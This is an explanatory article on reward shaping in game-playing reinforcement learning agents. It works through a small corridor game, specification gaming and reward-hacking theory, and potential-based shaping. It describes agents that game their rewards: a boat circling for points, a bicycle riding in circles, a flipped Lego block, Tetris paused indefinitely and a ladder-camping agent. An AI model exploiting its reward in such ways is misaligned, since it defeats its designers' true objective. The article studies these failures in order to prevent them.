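# Intermediate rewards and hand-designed inputs in game-playing agents: when they speed learning without changing the goal

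## The true objective, the training signal and the learner

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Many agents learn by playing. The agent tries moves and receives a score, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that higher scores become more likely. The obvious score is whether the agent won. This gives a beginner very little information, because a program that moves at random through a long game may lose thousands of times in a row, with little to distinguish one loss from another. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards or hand-designed inputs. An intermediate reward is a score for a step that seems to lead towards a win, such as capturing a piece or passing a checkpoint. Hand-designed inputs are quantities that human-written code computes from the game, such as the distance to the nearest enemy.

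Intermediate rewards and hand-designed inputs rest on someone's opinion about how to play, which can be wrong or incomplete. An agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. To predict when this will happen, it helps to distinguish the true objective (what the designers want from the agent) from the training signal (the numbers the training algorithm uses).

### A game as states, actions and rewards

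Researchers usually describe a game as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. In chess, that includes whether the king has moved, because a king that has moved cannot castle. The opponent's reply is part of the transition.

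The calculations from here on use a very small game called the corridor game. It has five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right on each turn, except that a left move from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, meaning one complete play of the game. Every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

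A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on an older paper with the same title, writes it as a function from states to actions, π: S → A. A policy may also assign probabilities to the actions and choose among them at random. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by γ:

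G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent that walks straight down the corridor collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. One wasted move at the start lowers that to 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy: V^π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, follow π]. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats in any state. It picks, in each state, the action with the highest expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next:

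π*(s) = argmaxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and V* is the value under optimal play.

Working backwards from the end of the corridor gives the optimal values. From cell 3, a move right gives an immediate reward of 1, so V*(3) = 1. From cell 2, the same move gives no reward but leads to cell 3, so V*(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same calculation gives V*(1) = 0.81 and V*(0) = 0.729. The table compares these values with the return from moving left once and then playing perfectly, and with the value of each cell for an agent that chooses every move by flipping a fair coin.

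| Cell | Optimal value (move right) | Left once, then optimal play | Coin-flipping policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.712 |

Moving right has a higher value than moving left in every cell, so the optimal policy is to move right in all four. The last column shows that value depends on the policy as well as the state. Cell 0 is worth 0.729 under the optimal policy and 0.275 under one that moves left or right at random.

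With γ = 1, every policy that eventually reaches cell 4 earns a return of exactly 1, even if it takes a thousand moves. For many games, that would match the true objective. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else makes the undiscounted expected return equal to the probability of winning, while a reward of −1 per step until a goal makes it minus the average time to get there. Both are easy to interpret, but with discounting the first return no longer equals the probability of winning. At γ = 0.9, a certain win on the tenth move has a return of 0.387, while a policy that wins on the fourth move only 60% of the time has an expected return of 0.437. Designers who care only about winning would choose the slower policy, even though its discounted return is lower.

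The sizes of the rewards matter too, even when their order is right. Knox's example is a self-driving car with a return of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 4, higher than the parked car's. Knox assumes that the people concerned would rather leave the car parked. So the training signal can differ from the true objective even before anyone adds anything to help the agent learn.

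### Two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using the rewards of single steps. Many of its algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of each state's value and correct it after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received and α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the difference between what the step suggests the state is worth and what the estimate was. The agent mostly picks the action that the estimates favour and now and then tries another, since it cannot learn about moves it never makes. (Other algorithms, which go by the name of policy gradients, change the policy's parameters directly and make actions more probable when high returns followed them.)

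In the corridor, with all estimates starting at 0 and α = 0.5, no estimate changes until the agent first reaches cell 4 by chance. That step raises the estimate for cell 3 to 0.5. If the agent then walks straight to the end in every later episode, the second win raises cell 3 to 0.75 and cell 2 to 0.225, the third raises cell 1 above zero, and the fourth does the same for cell 0. The effect of the reward therefore spreads back one cell per win. Working out which earlier moves deserve credit for a late reward is called the credit assignment problem, and this simple update solves it slowly.

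Evolutionary search discards the single steps. It keeps a population of policies, lets each play whole episodes, and gives each a total score, its fitness. The algorithm then copies the high scorers with small random changes and repeats. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant in which the "population" is a cloud of random variations around one neural network. They start from the network's parameters θ, draw n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ, play an episode with each varied network θ + σεᵢ to get its total reward Fᵢ, and update

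θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

so that the parameters drift in the directions that scored well. The number σ sets how large the variations are. OpenAI's *evolution strategies*, the company's plain-language account of the method, reduces the whole affair to a million numbers going in (the network's parameters) and one coming out (the total reward). The algorithm makes no use of the fact that a game took place in between.

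Discarding that much information meant that the method needed more play to learn, though less than one might have guessed. On most of the Atari video games that Salimans and colleagues tried, it needed between 3 and 10 times as much play to match the final performance of A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. But it ran very well on many machines at once. One hour of training, which took about as much computation as published one-day A3C runs, gave better results than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. Salimans and colleagues also give a reason to expect an advantage in long games. The statistical noise in a simple policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, because each step adds its own random choice of action, whereas the noise from varying the parameters once per episode does not depend on the episode's length.

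Salimans and colleagues list "indifference to the distribution of rewards (sparse or dense)" among the attractions of such methods. The algorithm is indifferent to when in an episode a reward arrives, but it still depends heavily on whether any member of the population earns one. Suppose an evolutionary search in the corridor considers only policies that fix one direction for each of cells 0 to 3, and stops each episode after 100 moves. Of the 16 such policies, only the one that goes right everywhere scores 1. The other fifteen score 0, including those that go the wrong way in only one cell, which end up shuttling between two cells or pushing against the left-hand wall. Selection therefore cannot favour any policy over another until chance produces the winning one. Salimans and colleagues met a related problem on some Atari games, where randomly varied networks tended to repeat one action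 whatever was on the screen. They had to change how the network processed its inputs before the variations behaved differently enough to gather occasional rewards.

### Where a designer can insert help

Designers most often intervene in the reward. They keep the task's own reward R and add a further reward F, so the agent trains on R′ = R + F. This creates a second game with the same states and moves but different payoffs, and, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, an optimal policy for the second game may be suboptimal in the first. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses separate symbols for the true and designed rewards, and measures success by how well the final policy does on the true one. This separation is less common than it should be. Knox and colleagues reviewed published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars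 and found eight papers that added such rewards and whose reward functions they could fully reconstruct. None of the eight explicitly separated the added rewards from the true ones.

The effect of an added reward depends on the kind of learner that receives it. *evolving stable strategies* (2017), a programmer's tutorial, explains that reinforcement learning needs a reward signal at every timestep (though it can be zero on most of them), while evolution strategies need only the final cumulative reward. A bonus for reaching cell 2 of the corridor gives a reinforcement learner a signal it can use when it enters that cell, whereas in an evolutionary run the same bonus only increases the total.

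Inputs are the second place where a designer can help the agent. A network that receives the corridor as a picture must first learn to find the agent in it, unless code supplies the cell number. Changing the inputs leaves the reward for every sequence of moves the same, but it can change which policies are open to the agent. If the code computes the new input from things the agent already observes, a large enough network could in principle have worked it out alone, so the input affects only how hard learning is. An input that reveals hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, can make better play possible. If the designed inputs replace the raw ones, they can make the best play impossible. For example, a chess program that received only a count of the pieces on each side could not distinguish positions that have the same count but call for different moves.

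Evolution adds a third place, the selection score. Instead of scoring corridor policies by whether they win, a designer could score them by the furthest cell they reach. Of the 16 policies, eight then score 0, four score 1, two score 2, one scores 3 and the winner scores 4. Any losing policy can now raise its score with a single change, to the first cell where it turns left, so the search can reach the winner one improvement at a time. The best policy is the same as before. Designers of evolutionary game experiments have had to write such fitness functions for much more complicated games.

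### Keeping the best policy and finding it sooner

We can ask whether an intermediate reward or hand-designed input leaves the best policy unchanged, and whether it makes that policy quicker to find. The answer to one question settles very little about the other.

Knox has a useful approach to the first, which is to rank all possible policies by expected return, given a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. The ranking doesn't depend on learning, so the question is only whether the added reward moves a different policy to the top. Multiplying all rewards by 10 never does, but it also gives the agent no new guidance. Knox warns that adding a constant to every step's reward is safe only if all the possible episodes from a given state last equally long. In the corridor, their lengths vary. If the agent gets a bonus c for every move, then from cell 3 it can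 finish at once for a return of 1 + c or wander forever for c + 0.9c + 0.81c + …, which equals 10c. Wandering has the higher return when c exceeds 1/9, so a bonus of 0.12 per move, about an eighth of the prize, is enough to make the best policy one that never finishes the game. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describes a family of added rewards that avoids this by construction, because they are built from differences in a "potential" assigned to each state.

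Learning speed, by contrast, can be defined only for a particular learner. It depends on the algorithm, how the agent explores, the network and how long the designers are prepared to wait. The fifteen losing corridor policies all score 0, which seriously hinders an evolutionary search restricted to them but only mildly hinders a reinforcement learner whose random moves soon carry it to cell 4.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the first question deserves. Knox generally advises specifying how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, which comes close to advising against added rewards altogether. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* instead looks for the reward that, when given to the agent, leads to the most reward by the designer's own measure. It calls this the optimal reward problem and cites ample work in which the helpful reward differs from the designer's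 own. The argument for this is that real training stops early. An agent with limited time or memory may never get near the optimal policy for the true reward, so a training signal with a slightly wrong optimum could still leave it playing better. That seems right, but it makes the choice of reward depend on the training set-up. With a longer run or a stronger algorithm, the agent may get close enough to the wrong optimum for the error to show. Under either view, it makes sense to follow Knox's recommendation to write the true reward first, add any shaping reward as a separate term, and plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps climbing while the true one stalls or falls, the agent is improving at something other than the true objective.

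## How an added reward changes the best policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, recommends rewarding a chess agent only for winning. Capturing pieces usually helps a player win, but an agent that was also rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes the general rule from the textbook's first edition, that designers shouldn't use the reward to teach an agent how to reach its goal. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of the queen, which a player protects only insofar as that helps them win.

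Rewarding captures can change the best move. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and each capture 0.1, with no discounting. The agent can give checkmate now for a reward of 1, or play on and take ten more pieces, at a 20% risk of losing the game afterwards. Playing on has an expected return of 0.8 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the best policy under this reward gives up a certain win. This happens even though the agent can take each piece only once. If an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, the best policy may never win.

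### Collecting the same bonus again

Suppose that the designer of the corridor game adds a bonus b for every move right, and doesn't charge for moves left. At cell 3, the agent can finish at once for 1 + b. It can also step back to cell 2 for nothing, return to cell 3 for b, and then finish. With discounting, that is worth

0 + 0.9b + 0.81(1 + b) = 0.81 + 1.71b

Stepping back is better when 0.81 + 1.71b exceeds 1 + b, which means b must exceed 0.19/0.71, or about 0.268. After stepping back and returning, the agent is in the same cell with the same choice, so if stepping back is better once, it is better every time. When b is above this threshold, the best policy is to walk to cell 3 and then move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

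The table gives returns from cell 0 for three policies, with one bonus below the break-even point and one above it.

| Policy | True return | Shaped return, b = 0.2 | Shaped return, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin for every move | 0.275 | 1.027 | 1.404 |
| Walk straight to cell 4 | 0.729 | 1.417 | 1.761 |
| Walk to cell 3, then shuttle | 0 | 1.233 | 1.849 |

With b = 0.3, an agent that progresses from random moves to walking straight increases both its shaped return and its true return. If it then discovers shuttling, its shaped return rises by another 5% and its true return falls to zero. A learner too weak to discover shuttling would have kept winning the game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments, where the true and proxy rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.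 *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, concludes that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss.

The break-even bonus depends heavily on the discount factor γ. It equals (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1) when γ is above about 0.618. Below that, the agent discounts the future so steeply that no bonus makes the detour worthwhile. At γ = 0.99 the break-even bonus is only about 0.02, or 2% of the prize, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. This is a problem for designers because long games need a discount factor close to 1 for a distant win to count for much.

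Subtracting b for every move left fixes the problem in the corridor. From cell 3, stepping back once and then finishing is now worth −b + 0.9b + 0.81(1 + b) = 0.81 + 0.71b, which is less than the 1 + b from finishing directly, for any positive b. Shuttling forever from cell 3 is worth −0.1b/0.19, a loss. Moving right is also best in the other three cells, however large the bonus, because the agent can no longer gain from a round trip. The potential functions of Ng, Harada and Russell extend this idea of taking back the bonus to games with any structure.

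In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal without penalising it for heading away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

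On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and moves away again without penalty during the other half. Marklund and colleagues describe the agent as circling the goal, but the original account puts the circles around the start. That makes more sense, because a bicycle on a steady circle around the goal never gets closer to it.

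Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions where each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With an extra 3 for each step forward, the agent gains 2 going forward and loses 1 going back, for a net gain of 1 per round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips will outweigh any reward for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their agent to balance and reach the goal, so the failure came from how they had rewarded progress, not from the difficulty of riding a bicycle.

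### CoastRunners and the missing reward for finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a trained agent collecting a reward in a loop, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

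The agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it raced boats better than people do.

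Krakovna and colleagues give a different account in DeepMind's article. They say the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the optimal policy to going in circles. They cite this as an example of poorly designed reward shaping and add that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy if they are not potential-based.

It matters which description is right, because they imply different remedies. According to OpenAI, which ran the experiment, the score was the game's own and there was no separate reward for finishing. Removing the reward for targets would therefore have left the agent with nothing to learn from. Rebuilding the reward from a potential wouldn't have helped either, since that method preserves the best policy of whatever reward the designers start with, and here that policy was already to go in circles. The designers would have had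 to write a reward for finishing. If the reward for targets had instead been an addition F to a true reward R for finishing, R alone would still have had the right best policy, and the designers could have removed F, made it smaller or rebuilt it from a potential.

CoastRunners is therefore weaker evidence about adding rewards than people often take it to be. It mainly shows the danger of using a ready-made measure as the reward. The bicycle is the better example of shaping, because Randløv and Alstrøm chose the reward for progress themselves. DeepMind's description is still partly right. The game's makers presumably put targets along the route to draw players around it, and human players already want to finish. The targets were intermediate rewards in that sense, but the agent received them without the goal they were meant to serve.

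### Putting off the end, or hurrying it

A bonus can also change the best policy through its effect on episode length. The corridor bonus gave the agent 0.12 for every move in any direction, so the agent could collect more of it just by keeping the game going, without revisiting anything in particular.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an odd version of this. Murphy wanted a program that could play Nintendo Entertainment System games without detailed knowledge of any of them. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually store facts such as the score, the level and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy recorded a person playing and had a program look for combinations of memory values that tended to go up during the recording. The program compared these values in order of importance,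 as dates are compared by year before month, so reaching a new world counted as progress even though the level number went back to 1. A second program then used an emulator to try out button presses and search for ones that made the values rise.

This worked well on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it and left it paused. It probably did this because every continuation it searched led to a loss and worse memory values, while pausing kept the values unchanged. Murphy's program searched a short way ahead and did not learn a policy, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a trained agent would do. It does show that a measure of progress can favour stopping play altogether if stopping is an available action.

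Agents can also stall without intermediate rewards. Suppose that an agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the kind of reward that Sutton and Barto recommend, and that it can pause forever for 0. If its chance of winning is less than even, it does best to pause. Even if the agent can't pause, discounting makes it attractive to delay a loss. At γ = 0.9, a loss on the next move has a return of −1, while a loss on the tenth move has a return of only −0.387. To prevent this kind of stalling, the designer has to change the rules, for example by adding a clock, or count an unfinished game as a loss.

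Penalties can have the opposite effect and make the agent quit too early. Suppose the corridor has a second exit, so that a left move from cell 0 ends the episode with no prize, and the designer adds a penalty of c per move to discourage dawdling. Walking from cell 0 to cell 4 now has a return of 0.729 − 3.439c, while leaving by the second exit has a return of −c. Once c exceeds about 0.299, the best policy is to leave on the first move, even though the penalty was meant to make the agent win faster. A smaller penalty would be harmless here but could be too large in a longer corridor, where it applies to more moves and the prize is discounted more.

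### How often a proxy can mislead

Some failures involve neither a loop nor the length of the game. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which stacking would raise. The agent flipped the red block over instead, which put its bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

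What the shuttling agent, the boat and the flipped block have in common is that some policy scores better on the training reward and worse on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The pair is hackable, for a given game and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

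J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no two policies in the set reverse in this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Ties don't count as reversals, so a reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other reward, though it is useless for training.

The condition is much stricter than keeping the best policy. In the corridor with b = 0.2, walking straight has the highest return under both rewards. But the pair is hackable because the shuttling policy has a higher shaped return than the coin-flipping policy, 1.233 against 1.027, and a lower true return, 0 against 0.275. The pair remains hackable for any smaller positive b. A policy that pushes against the left-hand wall nearly all the time and wins very rarely has a true return slightly above zero, and its shaped return can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy can therefore rank below the shuttling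 policy on the shaped reward and above it on the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite game once the set includes all policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. The only unhackable pairs are then trivial ones, where a reward gives all policies the same return, or equivalent ones, where the two rewards rank all policies identically. (Rewards built from a potential pass the test because they leave the whole ranking as it was.)

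The argument is simplest if an agent may also flip a weighted coin at the start of an episode and follow one of two policies throughout. Suppose that a non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable, and mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. As the share of the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the expected return rises steadily under each reward. For any other policy π, one mixture therefore matches its return under J₁, and one matches its return under J₂. If these mixtures need different shares of the best policy, say 40% and 60%, then a mixture with a 50% share has a higher return than π under J₁ and a lower one under J₂. An unhackable pair doesn't allow this reversal, so the shares must be equal. This applies to every π, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

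Skalse and colleagues use geometry to analyze policies that choose afresh at every move. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If you treat these visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which returns increase. The set of all policies fills a solid region of this space. If two rewards point in different directions, you can start from a policy inside the region and take a small step that raises one return and lowers the other. The same is true if you consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain a small solid region.

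The result is different for a finite set of policies because there are gaps between its points. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward then has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as the policies don't all have the same visit counts. They gradually turn the direction of the reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. The tie changes the ranking without reversing the order of any two policies.

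The corridor has a finite set of 16 policies that fix one direction per cell. One has a true return of 0.729 and the other fifteen have 0. A reversal would require one of those fifteen to have a higher shaped return than the policy that returns 0.729, which cannot happen while b is below 0.268. The same bonus of 0.2 is therefore unhackable over these 16 policies, but adding the coin-flipping policy makes it hackable.

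Even with finite sets, a plausible simplification can fail. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Roughly, a designer can leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing that remains.

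Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats both kinds of reversal alike, although a complicated policy with a high true return and a low proxy return does no harm if training never finds it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also does not account for how likely training is to visit the policies involved or how much true return is at stake, so a hackable pair might never cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

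A less strict definition considers only the proxy's best policy, which is the one training aims for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a version by Laidlaw and colleagues that applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. With coin-flipping as the reference, the corridor bonus passes this test at b = 0.2, where the best policy still wins, and fails at b = 0.3, where the best policy earns 0 and coin-flipping earns 0.275. This test seems more useful for a designer deciding whether to use a particular bonus, but it doesn't account for the possibility that training may stop at some other policy that does worse than the reference.

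### Treating a means as an end

Almost any proxy can mislead, but Marklund and colleagues identify one set of conditions under which the damage is severe. They study reward functions that confuse a state's reward with its value. A chess position with an extra queen has a high value because it often leads to a win, but it has no reward of its own. A designer who rewards the agent for reaching such positions is treating a means (an instrumental goal) as an end (a terminal goal).

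To measure the confusion, they write the training reward r̂ as a blend of the true reward r and the optimal value V*:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

up to a change of scale and an added constant. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. One might expect a small β to do little harm and perhaps some good, since the agent gets a reward for being in states that people consider promising.

Marklund and colleagues' counterexample has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. On each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run.

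With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves on, and it averages about 0.97 per step because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. If the reward at the instrumental goal rises from −1 to 5, a twentieth of M, and the other rewards stay the same, an agent that stays at that goal forever averages 5 per step, while one that keeps moving on averages about 1.03. The best policy is then to stay, but it averages −1 under the original reward, the worst any policy can get. Raising the reward at the instrumental goal to just 1 would also make staying the best policy.

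In the blend, the instrumental goal has almost as much value as the terminal goal, because reaching the instrumental goal leads directly to the terminal one. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 makes staying the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that staying also becomes the best policy for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

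They trace the result to two properties of the game. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them any number of times. The corridor has similar properties, although its returns are discounted and its episodes can end. The agent can enter cell 3 any number of times but cell 4 at most once. If the agent receives the blended reward for entering each cell, and the end of the game has a value of 0, shuttling gives a higher return than finishing when β exceeds about 0.095.

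A designer can introduce this confusion by adding any bonus for progress, and so can a language model that writes a reward function. Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on rewards that an algorithm learns from people's choices. Suppose people compare two single moves from the same position and choose according to the immediate reward plus the value of the position each move leads to. A common learning method assumes they considered only the reward. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the positions, the method then learns the value function, plus a constant, and treats it as the reward. If people compare longer stretches of play, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

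Something like this seems to have happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues discuss an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the game in 2018 with a learned reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could do so indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and mostly didn't jump up to catch him.

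These cases fit the explanation, but they don't confirm the theorem, which covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend. They also attribute part of the behaviour in *Private Eye* to a different error, because the agent sometimes jumped and missed, as if the learned reward gave credit for nearly catching the suspect. Before adding a bonus, a designer can still usefully check the two properties: whether the agent could stay near the rewarded state, and whether reaching the real goal would end the bonus.

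Knowledge about good moves can also enter the reward as the optimal advantage, which is the value of taking an action minus the value of acting optimally from the same state. Marklund and colleagues contrast their result with work by Knox and others on this quantity. In the corridor, a right move has an advantage of 0 in every cell, while a left move from cell 3 has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. An agent that receives the advantage as its reward gets a negative reward for each mistake and 0 for each optimal move. No loop can then earn more than optimal play, and the optimal policies stay optimal. This depends on having the correct advantage values, though. When Knox and others used learned rewards that only approximated the advantage, agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

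## Rewards built from a potential function

Charging for left moves stopped the shuttling in the corridor, but in a game with thousands of states no designer can list every way forward and set a price for every way back. Ng, Harada and Russell found a rule that sets these prices automatically. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the added reward

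F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward F is γ times the potential Φ of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb from one point to another depends on their heights and not on the path between them. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy exact by defining a discounted gradient, so that F is the gradient of Φ.

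Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the rewards R + F and R have the same optimal policies. The potential can be almost any function of the state, even one that gives high values to unpromising states. It must still meet a few conditions, and the one designers most easily get wrong is that it should be 0 wherever an episode ends.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.25 times the cell number in cells 0 to 3, and 0 in cell 4. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives added rewards of 0.225, 0.2, 0.175 and −0.75. The first, for example, is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0. Their discounted sum is

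0.225 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.175 − 0.729 × 0.75 = 0

The agent gets a shaping bonus on each of its first three moves. On the fourth, it gets a penalty that cancels all three bonuses, but it also gets the goal reward of 1, which is larger than the penalty.

The agent no longer gains by shuttling between cells 2 and 3. A step back from cell 3 gives a reward of -0.3 and the step forward again gives 0.175, so with discounting each round trip loses 0.1425. If the agent shuttles forever, these losses exactly cancel the reward it collected on its way to cell 3, so its shaped return from cell 0 is 0, the same as its true return.

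### Why the best policy stays the same

The shortest proof follows the agent through one episode. If it passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted added rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same is true for every other state along the way. After these terms cancel, the sum is

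γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 because γᴺ does, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, and Knox's ranking of policies by expected return stays the same.

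The original proof, which Klassen sets out, works with single moves. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

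Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The reward on the right is now R + F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), this becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)]

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped game. With discounting and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must give the optimal action values of the shaped game. In any state, Q̂ differs from Q* by the same number for every action, so the same action comes out on top.

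The table shows shaped returns in the corridor. Each is the true return from the same cell minus the cell's potential.

| Cell | Potential | Move right, then optimal play | Move left, then optimal play | Coin-flipping policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.406 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.229 | −0.028 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.038 |

In cell 3, moving right returns 0.19 more than moving left, just as it did without the added reward. The gap would be the same if the designer got the potential backwards and made it −0.25 times the cell number, since the two returns would then be 1.75 and 1.56. A backwards potential can mislead a learner for a long time, but the best policy stays the same.

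Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, so potential-based rewards also preserve near-optimal policies. If a policy's shaped return from some state is within 0.05 of the best possible shaped return, its true return from that state is also within 0.05 of the best possible. This matters because training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The guarantee applies to differences between returns, though, and their ratios can change a lot. For example, coin-flipping from cell 3 earns 71% of the optimal true return, but its shaped return is negative while the optimal shaped return is positive.

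Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another proof using discounted visit counts, which Skalse and colleagues treat as coordinates. The agent gains γΦ(s) each time it enters a state and loses Φ(s) each time it leaves. In an endless game the agent leaves every state it enters, so these gains and losses cancel except for the starting state's potential. In the geometric picture, all policies have the same value along the direction of a potential-based reward.

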